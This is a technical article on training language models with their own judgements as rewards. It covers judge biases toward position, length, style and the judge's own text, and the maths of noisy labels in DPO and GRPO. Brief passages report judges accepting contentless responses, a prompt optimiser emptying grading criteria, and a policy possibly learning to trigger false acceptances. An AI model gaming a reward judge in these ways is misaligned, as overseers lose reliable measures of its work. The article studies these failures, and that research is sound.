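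The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second, although neither round included new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suspect that grading improved because it is itself a form of instruction following. But people wrote the answers in this test, so it doesn't measure self-reward fidelity, the judge's accuracy on what the current policy produces. How often the answers with a perfect grade were also the ones people ranked highest rose in the first round and slipped back in the second.

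Results were less favourable on tests with an answer key. Between the start of self-rewarding and the end of the second round, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions. On MT-Bench, however, GPT-4's grades for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 10. Yuan and colleagues note that few of their training prompts resembled such tasks, so some loss is unsurprising. The gains were in the style and helpfulness of answers to everyday requests, which have no answer key.

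The average length of those answers on AlpacaEval also rose by a factor of 2.3 over the two rounds, and language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. Language models supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a shared bias toward longer answers could account for part of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. Their human evaluation also found an improvement, but it covered only 50 instructions and the researchers did the rating themselves, though without knowing which model had written each answer.

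*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides a better test of the length explanation. It changes how pairs are picked by treating answers with scores near the maximum as equally good and choosing the shortest of them. The rejected answer is the longest of those with scores near the minimum. If scores run from 1 to 5 and "near" means within a quarter of that range, the chosen answer is the shortest that scores at least 4, and the rejected answer is the longest that scores at most 2. The evaluation used a version of the AlpacaEval win rate that corrects for length.

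| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Self-rewarding with length control | The same, with judge training |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training on grading examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers were about as long at the end as at the start, so length can't explain most of the ten-point gain in the middle column. The final result with judge training, 39.4%, is also slightly above the 38.8% of SPPO, a similar method that relies on a separate reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data. The benefit of training the judge is less clear, because the columns differed by only 0.6 points after round 3 and then by 4 points after round 4, and neither round included judge training. GPT-4 judged this benchmark too, so a preference it shares with the self-judge, other than for length, could still inflate both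 columns.

### What a direct verdict leaves unused

A comparison from October 2026 avoids part of this problem by using tasks with human labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* trained Qwen3.5-9B with several rewards, none of which used the training data's labels. The tasks were to explain people's intentions in videos (IntentQA), recognise sentiment (MOSEI), detect humour (UR-FUNNY) and respect a user's preferences from earlier in a conversation (PrefEval). The table shows the change in points from the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

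| Source of the reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict of a frozen self-judge | +2.1 | +2.5 | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Agreement among the model's answers | +1.5 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Comparative evidence | +3.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +30.7 |

Direct self-judging improved results slightly on three tasks and worsened them on the fourth. The comparative method did better on all four, with the same frozen model as judge. For every pair of different answers, the model writes short claims favouring one over the other. If "Nice job" is praise in one answer and sarcasm in another, a claim might be that the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The model then checks each claim against the recording or text, without having to choose between the answers. An answer's score is the share of claims in its favour that hold, minus the share of claims against it that hold,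 and only the highest-scoring answer is rewarded.

Since no stronger model took part, the extra gain must come from knowledge that the direct verdict did not bring out. Where the self-judge had ranked a wrong answer above a correct one, the comparative method reversed the order in 50% of cases on MOSEI and 43% on UR-FUNNY. Increasing the number of claims from one to twelve raised the accuracy of the final verdict on MOSEI from 54% to 69%. The generation-verification gap applies a second time here, because checking whether a voice sounds flat is easier than deciding whether a remark is a joke.

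The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the researchers who developed the method also implemented the versions it beat. On IntentQA, the method's lead over direct judging was within one standard deviation, and a language model graded the answers on both IntentQA and PrefEval. The gains on MOSEI and UR-FUNNY are more reliable because they were measured by agreement with fixed labels.

### Where the gains stop

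If self-training draws on knowledge that a model already has, the improvement should eventually stop. Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. Some of the early improvement came from learning to put answers in the format that the test required, which is why the 7B and 14B models were more accurate after the first round than the filtered answers they had trained on.

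The arithmetic example shows how a gap can close before accuracy is perfect. The faulty judge accepted the correct answer, 408, both with and without working, and the wrong answer 418. Suppose training removes 398, the wrong answer it rejected, and leaves the other three equally likely. The judge now accepts everything the policy writes, so its J on the policy's answers is zero and so is the gap. The judge grades each answer as it did before, but the policy no longer writes the one it rejected. Another round of training therefore changes nothing, and accuracy stays at 67%.

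The model's answers also become less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of k answers to a question was correct. Over successive rounds of training, this rose for small k but fell for large k. They suggest that when the judge fails to identify a rare correct answer, training eliminates it and the model converges on a wrong one.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Phantom Gains* whether self-training teaches a model to solve problems that it could hardly ever solve before. Counting such problems is error-prone. When they tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one greedy answer per problem each time, it appeared to have learned six and forgotten nine. They therefore drew 128 answers per problem and compared every trained model with repeated tests of the untrained one. They trained each model for three rounds, on about 250 selected answers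 per round, and tested it on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition. The untrained model had solved 22 of these problems at most five times each, in 1,408 attempts per problem.

| Training answers | Change in accuracy, in points | Clear improvements among the 22 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, selected by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 in three runs | 2, 1 and 0 |
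| The model's own, selected with the answer key | +1.8 in one run | 2 |
| Written by a stronger model, selected with the answer key | +13.0, +14.7 and +15.8 in three runs | 10, 11 and 8 |

In the middle row, an answer key selected the training data with essentially no mistakes about final answers, yet training on the model's own correct answers achieved little. Better labels could not have helped much in this set-up, because the policy rarely produced anything worth selecting on the hardest problems. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between the stronger model's answers and the self-generated ones was not statistically significant, so the result applies to problems that the untrained model could solve, but only rarely.

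On a separate set of 1,163 problems of middling difficulty for the model, training on its own correct answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model no longer reliably solved 106 problems that it had solved before. About eight such losses appear by chance when the same test is run on an untrained model. Xu and colleagues used one model and short training runs that adjusted only a small set of added weights, and none of their methods used a written self-judgement, so longer training or a different judge may achieve more. But their results fit the sharpening account well, because self-training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

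### What laboratories add from outside

Few of these systems are trained only on their own verdicts. Yuan and colleagues began with human-written answers and human rankings, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used the same grading examples but started from a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues point out that people can shape training through objectives, initial data, tools and independent audits even when nobody labels individual answers. Commercial developers that use self-judgement also tie it to something outside the model, and these outside sources differ in how directly they can reveal a wrong verdict.

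Anthropic explains in its announcement *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that Claude uses a written constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. People wrote the constitution's principles, so the model judges responses by a standard it did not invent. Whether a ranking is right still depends on how the model interprets those principles, and if it misreads one, it may make the same mistake when it answers and when it ranks.

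*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model that compares its own answers to open-ended requests in pairs, using written rubrics. Moonshot first trains the model as a critic on preference data, then keeps updating the critic during reinforcement learning with answers that software can verify. Moonshot hopes that as the critic gets better at judging these answers, it will also get better at judging essays and advice, where errors are harder to detect.

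DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, checks the model's self-assessments. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) covers mathematical proofs, for which a correct final answer is not enough. Human experts scored an initial set of proofs, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to reproduce their scores. The model that writes proofs also grades them, and it is rewarded both for the quality of the proof and for a grade that matches the verifier's. It therefore earns more by reporting a flaw in its proof than by declaring the flawed proof correct.

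## Where do the errors in self-evaluation come from?

Suppose a model gives one of its own answers a 4, and an oracle gives the same answer a 3. The judge may give every answer a point too many, it may favour some feature of this answer, or the extra point may be chance. A single grade can't show which of these happened, but they affect training differently. The score of answer y to prompt x has four parts:

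$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + a(x) + b(x,y) + e$$

Here q is the answer's true quality, a is an offset that all answers to the prompt share, b is a bias that depends on the answer, and e is random scatter, which changes each time the judge grades. DPO and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, and in a comparison the offset cancels:

$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

When two answers are compared by their scores, bias cancels only if it affects both scores equally. A judge that scores every answer one point too high therefore does no harm, unless so many answers reach the top of the scale that they tie. The extra point does matter if the software keeps every answer above a fixed score. A bonus for length cancels when the two answers are equally long, but otherwise it favors the longer one.

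Scatter and bias can both reverse a label, but averaging repeated grades reduces only the scatter. Suppose one answer is a point better than another, and the scatter in each grade is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The judge then ranks the worse answer higher 24% of the time. If the judge also gives the worse answer an extra 1.5 points for its length, this rises to 64%. Averaging three grades per answer lowers the error rate without the length bias from 24% to 11%, but raises the rate with it from 64% to 73%, because there is less scatter to offset the bias.

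Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training pair also selects for scoring errors. If four answers are equally good, the top score is on average about one point too high and the bottom score about one point too low, yet DPO trains the model to prefer the top-scoring answer.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the false-positive rate acts as the offset. *Checking the Checkers* shows that if errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, wrong answers receive an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and correct answers receive that rate plus Youden's J. Subtracting the group average removes the false-positive rate and leaves a difference of J between correct and wrong answers. The survey calls such errors *random*, and calls errors *systematic* if they depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format.

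### Scatter, coarse grades and near-ties

Repeated judgements can vary little when the judge gives a short verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their one-word replies with the majority view of 100 people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0 to 0.5 lowered the accuracy of the panel's majority vote only from 72.0% to 71.8%. The correlation between the models' errors stayed at 0.39, although extra independent variation would have lowered it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that repeating an unchanged test of 9 to 100 cases usually changed the total by at most one case. However, verdicts that change in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, and a judge that writes out its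 reasoning has more room to vary.

Coarse grades add rounding errors. If the judge rounds to whole points, answers worth 3.4 and 3.6 receive a 3 and a 4 and form a training pair. Answers worth 3.6 and 4.4 both receive a 4 and count as a tie, although they differ more in quality.

A pairwise verdict avoids rounding but can force a choice between answers of nearly equal quality. With the scatter from the example above, a judge comparing answers that differ by 0.2 points picks the wrong one 44% of the time, and a hard label records its choice as certain. In the CREAM paper, Wang and colleagues give an example in which people rate two answers highly, but successive versions of the same model rank them in opposite orders. They argue that forcing the model to rank such answers produces noisy labels, and that the resulting errors can accumulate over repeated training.

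### Order, length and style

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because it comes first or second. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models choose between two summaries of a news article, then swapped the order. GPT-4 reversed its verdict in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 89%. The bias persists in newer models. All nine of Kohli's judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to favour the first answer on RewardBench, even though the prompt warned them against doing so.

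Position bias depends on an answer's place in the prompt rather than its content. Shuffling the answers therefore turns the bias into random error, and a judge that always picks the first answer then produces labels no better than coin tosses. Running the judge on both orders and averaging the probabilities, as SELF-JUDGE does, removes most of the effect.

Length and style are part of the answer itself, so shuffling and repeated grading don't remove a preference for them. A preference for length may have affected the grades in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, and style can be just as influential. Wahi found that a judge of code gave too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment with a process reward model, a network that scores individual reasoning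 steps. After a policy had trained against this model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's answers.

According to the same survey, judges sometimes accept a response that has no content, only a stock opening phrase or a single symbol such as a colon. Llama-3-70B accepted these wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time.

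### Preference for one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues also found that the models rated their own summaries higher than those written by other models and people. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, this self-preference grew roughly in proportion to how accurately they recognised it. The correlation suggests that recognition may cause self-preference, but doesn't prove it.

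*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured how far such a preference departs from human judgement, using conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models in the study, and some weaker models undervalued their own answers.

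Wataoka and colleagues trace a model's preference for its own text to *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds each next word of a text easy to predict. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written them. In self-rewarding training, the model writes all the answers, so a fixed bonus for its own text would cancel out, but perplexity still varies from answer to answer. A judge with this bias would give its highest scores to the policy's most typical answers, putting unusual but correct solutions at a disadvantage.

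A model's preference for its own answers can also be justified, since a strong model's answer is often the better one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, they compared Qwen2.5-72B's choices when only one of two answers was correct. When the model preferred its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge.

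A judge might choose its own wrong answer because it favours its own work, or because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being better than a correct one, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This result rests on only 20 questions and uses probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues counted verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B rated its own wrong answers slightly lower than other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, the replacement accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, although about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

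Some judges favour their own answers, but the effect is small on average, and judges choose other models' wrong answers nearly as often as their own wrong ones. This offers limited reassurance for self-training, where a model compares only its own answers. Favouritism would cancel out in those comparisons, but the model's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones would still cause errors in the labels.

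### Mistakes that survive a second look

A model that makes a mistake while answering may repeat it while grading. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and judges on nine sets of problems. Better solvers tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other model families. Judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

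One explanation is that strong models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a finished Qwen3 answer contains a mistake, the model has often already checked its work and missed it, so it is likely to miss the mistake again on a second check.

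Seeing the proposed answer can also influence the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K without writing out its reasoning, which lowered its accuracy to 21%. The same model then judged the answers and accepted 96% of the correct ones but also 65% of the wrong ones, so its J was 0.31. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the result, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%.

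Working independently, the model could solve about 93% of the problems, so it could have rejected most of these answers, but seeing them influenced its verdicts. The size of the improvement depends on the fact that the policy could not reason in writing. If the policy had already reasoned at length, a judge solving the problem again would more often make the same mistake.

### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

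In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 72% of all answers although only 21% were correct. Whether such overconfidence harms training depends on whether it affects all answers alike. For example, doubling the log-odds of the self-scores in the arithmetic example changes them from 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.99, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.01. The new scores are more extreme but in the same order, so DPO with hard labels would use the same pair. Soft labels would change because they record the probabilities.

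A model that is overconfident about particular wrong answers can rank them above correct ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with its own wrong solutions. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges were about as uncertain about their own wrong answers as about those of other models, so a judge's confidence does not indicate whether a mistake is its own.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably correct self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for other models' wrong answers, found that reasoning had mixed effects and tended to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

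### When judge and policy fail together

Mistakes that the judge shares with the policy do more harm than independent ones. Suppose the judge solves each problem itself and accepts the policy's answer only if the two answers match. The policy and judge are the same model, so their answers come from the same distribution. The table shows one question that the model usually gets right and another that it usually gets wrong.

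| | Usually right | Usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct answer | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of a common wrong answer | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of a rare wrong answer | 10% | 10% |
| True-positive rate | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Youden's J | 0.53 | −0.43 |

The judge's verdicts favour the correct answer on the first question, where the policy already prefers it, and the common mistake on the second, where the policy needs correction. An independent judge with the first column's error rates on both questions would have a J of 0.53 on each, and could correct the policy on the second.

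Real judges show part of this pattern. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in other subjects. The judges accepted correct answers more reliably on easier problems. One judge wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter (*Checking the Checkers*). Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the answer with their own solution. On hard problems, the judge's solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections.

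The rate at which judges caught wrong answers depended much more on which model had written the answers than on the difficulty of the problems, which had no consistent relation to the rate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Even with better judges, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates levelled off at about 0.65 on hard mathematics problems (0.5 is chance).

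Adding other models to the panel helps less than their number suggests, because their mistakes overlap as well. Kohli measured the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

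The human labels may exaggerate the problem, since many of these sentences are ambiguous. But the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, so using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

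This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that judges from other families are better at catching a solver's mistakes. They measured whether a judge shares the solver's mistakes, while Kohli measured whether judges share mistakes with one another. Zhou's GSM8K experiment shows both effects. Before any training on the judge's verdicts, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the policy's wrong answers. All three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, which is more than the 24% expected if their errors were independent, but still an improvement on the self-judge alone.

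### Measuring a self-judge

A test of how accurately a model grades its own answers has to reproduce the conditions of training. The tester samples several answers per prompt from the current policy, has the judge grade them with the same prompt and settings as in training, and compares the verdicts with an oracle. Zhou's version of this test, the *hidden-anchor audit*, uses an answer key that never appears in a prompt or a reward. The tester needs to report the true-positive and false-positive rates separately, because a single accuracy figure also depends on how often the policy answers correctly.

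How often a judge agrees with the answer key depends partly on how often the policy is right. Zhou's judge agrees with the key in 48% of cases when the policy is right 21% of the time. If the policy were right 84% of the time, and the judge still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates, it would agree with the key in 87% of cases.

Estimating the false-positive rate also takes more samples when the policy is accurate. An estimate of 65% from 100 wrong answers has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Collecting 100 wrong answers from a policy that is right 95% of the time takes about 2,000 samples, and the same precision requires more if many of the samples come from the same few prompts.

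A judge can look accurate when results are pooled across prompts and still be useless for training. Suppose the policy answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the judge accepts every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one. Over both questions, the true-positive rate is 0.9, the false-positive rate is 0.1 and J is 0.8. But within each question all the answers get the same verdict, so J is 0 and GRPO has no signal to train on. The verdicts only separate the easy question from the hard one, and that difference is part of the offset that cancels. A test therefore has to compare answers to the same prompt, and for DPO it should include the pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring answers that training would use.

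A fixed benchmark can mislead for each of these reasons. Its answers usually come from other models, whose mistakes may be easier to detect than the policy's. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models judged their own answers more accurately, but that filtering by these judgments improved their answers no more than it did for weaker models. They recommend directly measuring the gain from filtering, which is essentially the generation-verification gap.

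The choice of metric can make a useless judge look better than a working one. In one of Wahi's systems, a language model graded 54 collections of code from 1 to 5, and an automatic optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the grades closer to reference scores. The optimiser replaced the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced no usable grades, so the software filled in a 3 every time, yet the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. If these grades were used as rewards, every response in a group would receive the same reward.

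Even a careful measurement of the judge's errors applies only to the policy that wrote the tested answers. The tests need repeating during training because the policy's answers change, and the judge can start to accept a larger share of the wrong ones.

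## What do wrong labels do to a policy update?

A wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but training adds up the pushes from thousands of labels. If errors are random, the correct labels outweigh them and the policy still improves, though more slowly. But if errors recur on the same questions every time, those questions have no correct labels to outweigh them. The formulas for DPO and GRPO show how large these effects are, and researchers have tested them by deliberately corrupting rewards.

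### Flipped pairs in DPO

Take a pair in which one answer is truly better, and let m be the margin by which the policy favours it. The judge labels the pair correctly with probability 1 − e and the wrong way round with probability e. The expected DPO loss mixes the losses for the two labels, and its slope has a simple form:

$$\bar L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\,\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\bar L}{dm} = \sigma(m) - (1-e)$$

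At the start of training, m is 0 and σ(m) is 0.5. The size of the slope is then 0.5 if every label is correct and 0.3 if 20% are wrong, so the policy starts learning at 60% of the normal speed. In general, errors multiply the first step by 1 − 2e, which is zero when half the labels are wrong.

Errors also change where training ends. With perfect labels the slope is negative at every m, so the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart. With errors, the slope reaches zero at a finite margin:

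$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For e = 0.2 this margin is 1.39, and the average update reduces any larger margin. This happens because DPO gives more weight to labels that contradict the policy. At a margin of 1.39, a correct label has a weight of 0.2 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.8, so one wrong label cancels four correct ones, which is the ratio in which they occur.

A margin of 1.39 is still a strong preference. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of the better answer against the worse one have risen about a million-fold since the start of training. Random errors at this rate limit the policy's confidence but leave the two answers in the right order. This calculation assumes the policy sees many labels for the same pair, or for pairs it has to treat alike. Training data usually contain each pair only once, so if a large model memorises individual pairs, there are no correct labels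 to offset a wrong one.

### Pairs made of noise

The error rate is highest for answers of similar quality, and picking the best- and worst-scored answers can hide how similar they are. If the answers are equally good and their scores vary normally with a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest scores differ on average by 2.06 points in a group of four and 2.85 in a group of eight. Neither answer is better, so e is effectively 0.5. Each of these pairs still changes the weights, even though on average they teach the policy nothing.

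Requiring a minimum gap between the two scores removes few such pairs. A gap of at least one point appears in about 90% of groups of four equal answers and in more than 99% of groups of eight. Sampling more answers also makes a meaningless label look more certain, because it widens the gap. If the software treats the scores as Bradley-Terry rewards, a gap of 2.06 corresponds to an 89% chance that the first answer is better, and a gap of 2.85 to a 95% chance.

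When the answers do differ in quality, the same procedure also selects for real quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of half a point and the scatter in scores is still one point. In a group of four, the best and worst scores then differ by 2.30 points on average, of which 0.46 points are a real difference in quality. Two answers picked at random and ordered by score would differ in quality by only 0.25 points on average. Best-worst pairing nearly doubles the real difference, but scoring errors still account for four fifths of the gap in scores.

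### One wrong verdict in a group

When a judge's errors are random, the average rewards of good and bad responses differ by Youden's J, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation s of the rewards. Rad and colleagues derive the resulting gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses:

$$\text{advantage gap} = \frac{J}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{a\,(1-a)}$$

Here a is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. Suppose 80% of the responses are bad, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Then J is 0.3, a is 0.66, s is 0.47 and the gap is 0.63. With a perfect judge, a is 0.2, s is 0.4 and the gap is 2.5, so the imperfect judge's signal is about a quarter as strong.

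Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the effect of a verdict that differs from the rest of its group. If all eight responses in a group are correct and the judge wrongly rejects one, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The rejected response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. With a perfect judge, all eight advantages would be zero. In a group of G responses, a single verdict that differs from all the others always produces an advantage of size √(G − 1), which is almost 8 for a group of 64.

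A judge that randomly rejects 10% of correct responses disturbs 57% of these all-correct groups of eight. Since each response is equally likely to be rejected, the resulting errors in the updates cancel out over many groups and only make training less steady. They don't cancel if the judge keeps rejecting the same kind of correct response, such as a solution that uses an unusual method.

### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

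To see where repeated updates lead, Rad and colleagues follow the share p of correct responses to a single prompt. An average GRPO update changes the log-odds of a correct response by p(1 − p) times the advantage gap. Converting log-odds back into a probability adds another factor of p(1 − p), so p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive as long as p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction:

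- If J is above zero, p rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, p has no average direction and only drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, p falls towards 0.

In the example with a J of 0.3, p starts at 20% and initially rises about a quarter as fast as it would with a perfect judge. According to the formula, it takes about 3.2 times as many steps to reach 90%, which is close to Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that training needs 1/J times as many steps. They call this "rate, not fate", because an imperfect judge with a positive J delays the outcome without changing it.

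The full version of the theory, which allows several correct and several wrong responses, also predicts a loss of variety. When J is positive, the correct response that was most probable at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, and when J is negative, the most common mistake displaces the other mistakes.

"Rate, not fate" rests on several assumptions. The judge's errors must depend only on whether a response is correct, and J must stay positive as the policy changes. The policy must already produce some correct responses, since the formula gives no change when p is 0. The theory also treats each prompt separately, although a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training must also continue for long enough and without a KL penalty.

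A KL penalty adds a second term to the formula. With ℓ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) for the log-odds and p₀ for the reference model's share of correct responses, the rate becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2 - \beta\,p(1-p)\big(\ell(p) - \ell(p_0)\big)$$

The policy stops improving when the two terms balance. If β is a tenth of η and p starts at 20%, the policy settles at about 87% correct with a perfect judge, but at about 59% with the judge from the example. Further training doesn't close this gap, so with a KL penalty, random errors both slow learning and lower the final accuracy.

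### Tests with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B without a KL penalty on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and unit tests determined which were correct. The researchers then flipped some of these verdicts at random, independently for each program. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

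| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed at zero and fell when J was negative. The collapse in the last row is much faster than expected for a J of −0.1. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating policy may write responses that exceed the length limit. The software cuts these off and gives them no reward, which would push J down further. The runs were too short to show whether the policies with imperfect judges would eventually catch up.

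The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections here. The advantage gap at the start of training explains this better than the account by Rad and colleagues, who relate it to how quickly errors disappear late in training. Their formulas predict faster late progress for the judge that never rejects a correct program. At 12.8% accuracy, the gap is 1.56 for the judge that makes only false rejections and 0.68 for the one that makes only false acceptances, because the first judge accepts so few programs that each accepted one gets a large advantage. For a policy that is 90% accurate, the same formula reverses the order, with gaps of 0.68 and 1.76. This comparison applies only to random errors, since a policy may also learn to trigger false acceptances.

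Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even greater tolerance of wrong labels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to predict the expected reward. For a randomly chosen share of the questions, they flipped the rewards of all four sampled answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% without flips and at 72.02% when rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, where J is only 0.2. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed, as the theory predicts.

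Much of this improvement did not depend on correct labels. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the final answer and rewarded 40 phrases that often appear in careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. With correct labels, the peak was only 5.6 points higher. Flipping the labels on 40% of the questions removed 3.8 of those points, which by this measure is about two thirds of what the labels contributed.

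Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when they flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. PPO may have contributed, because it doesn't compare answers within a group. A weak model often gets all four answers to a question wrong. A flip then gives all four a reward of 1 and PPO can reinforce them, whereas GRPO would give them advantages of zero.

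Results on Qwen models need particular caution. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy and random rewards on Qwen2.5 did not carry over to Llama or OLMo, another family of open models. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of them before. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that a model's tolerance for noise depends on how well it already fits the task, so a model may tolerate noise in mathematics and be sensitive to it elsewhere.

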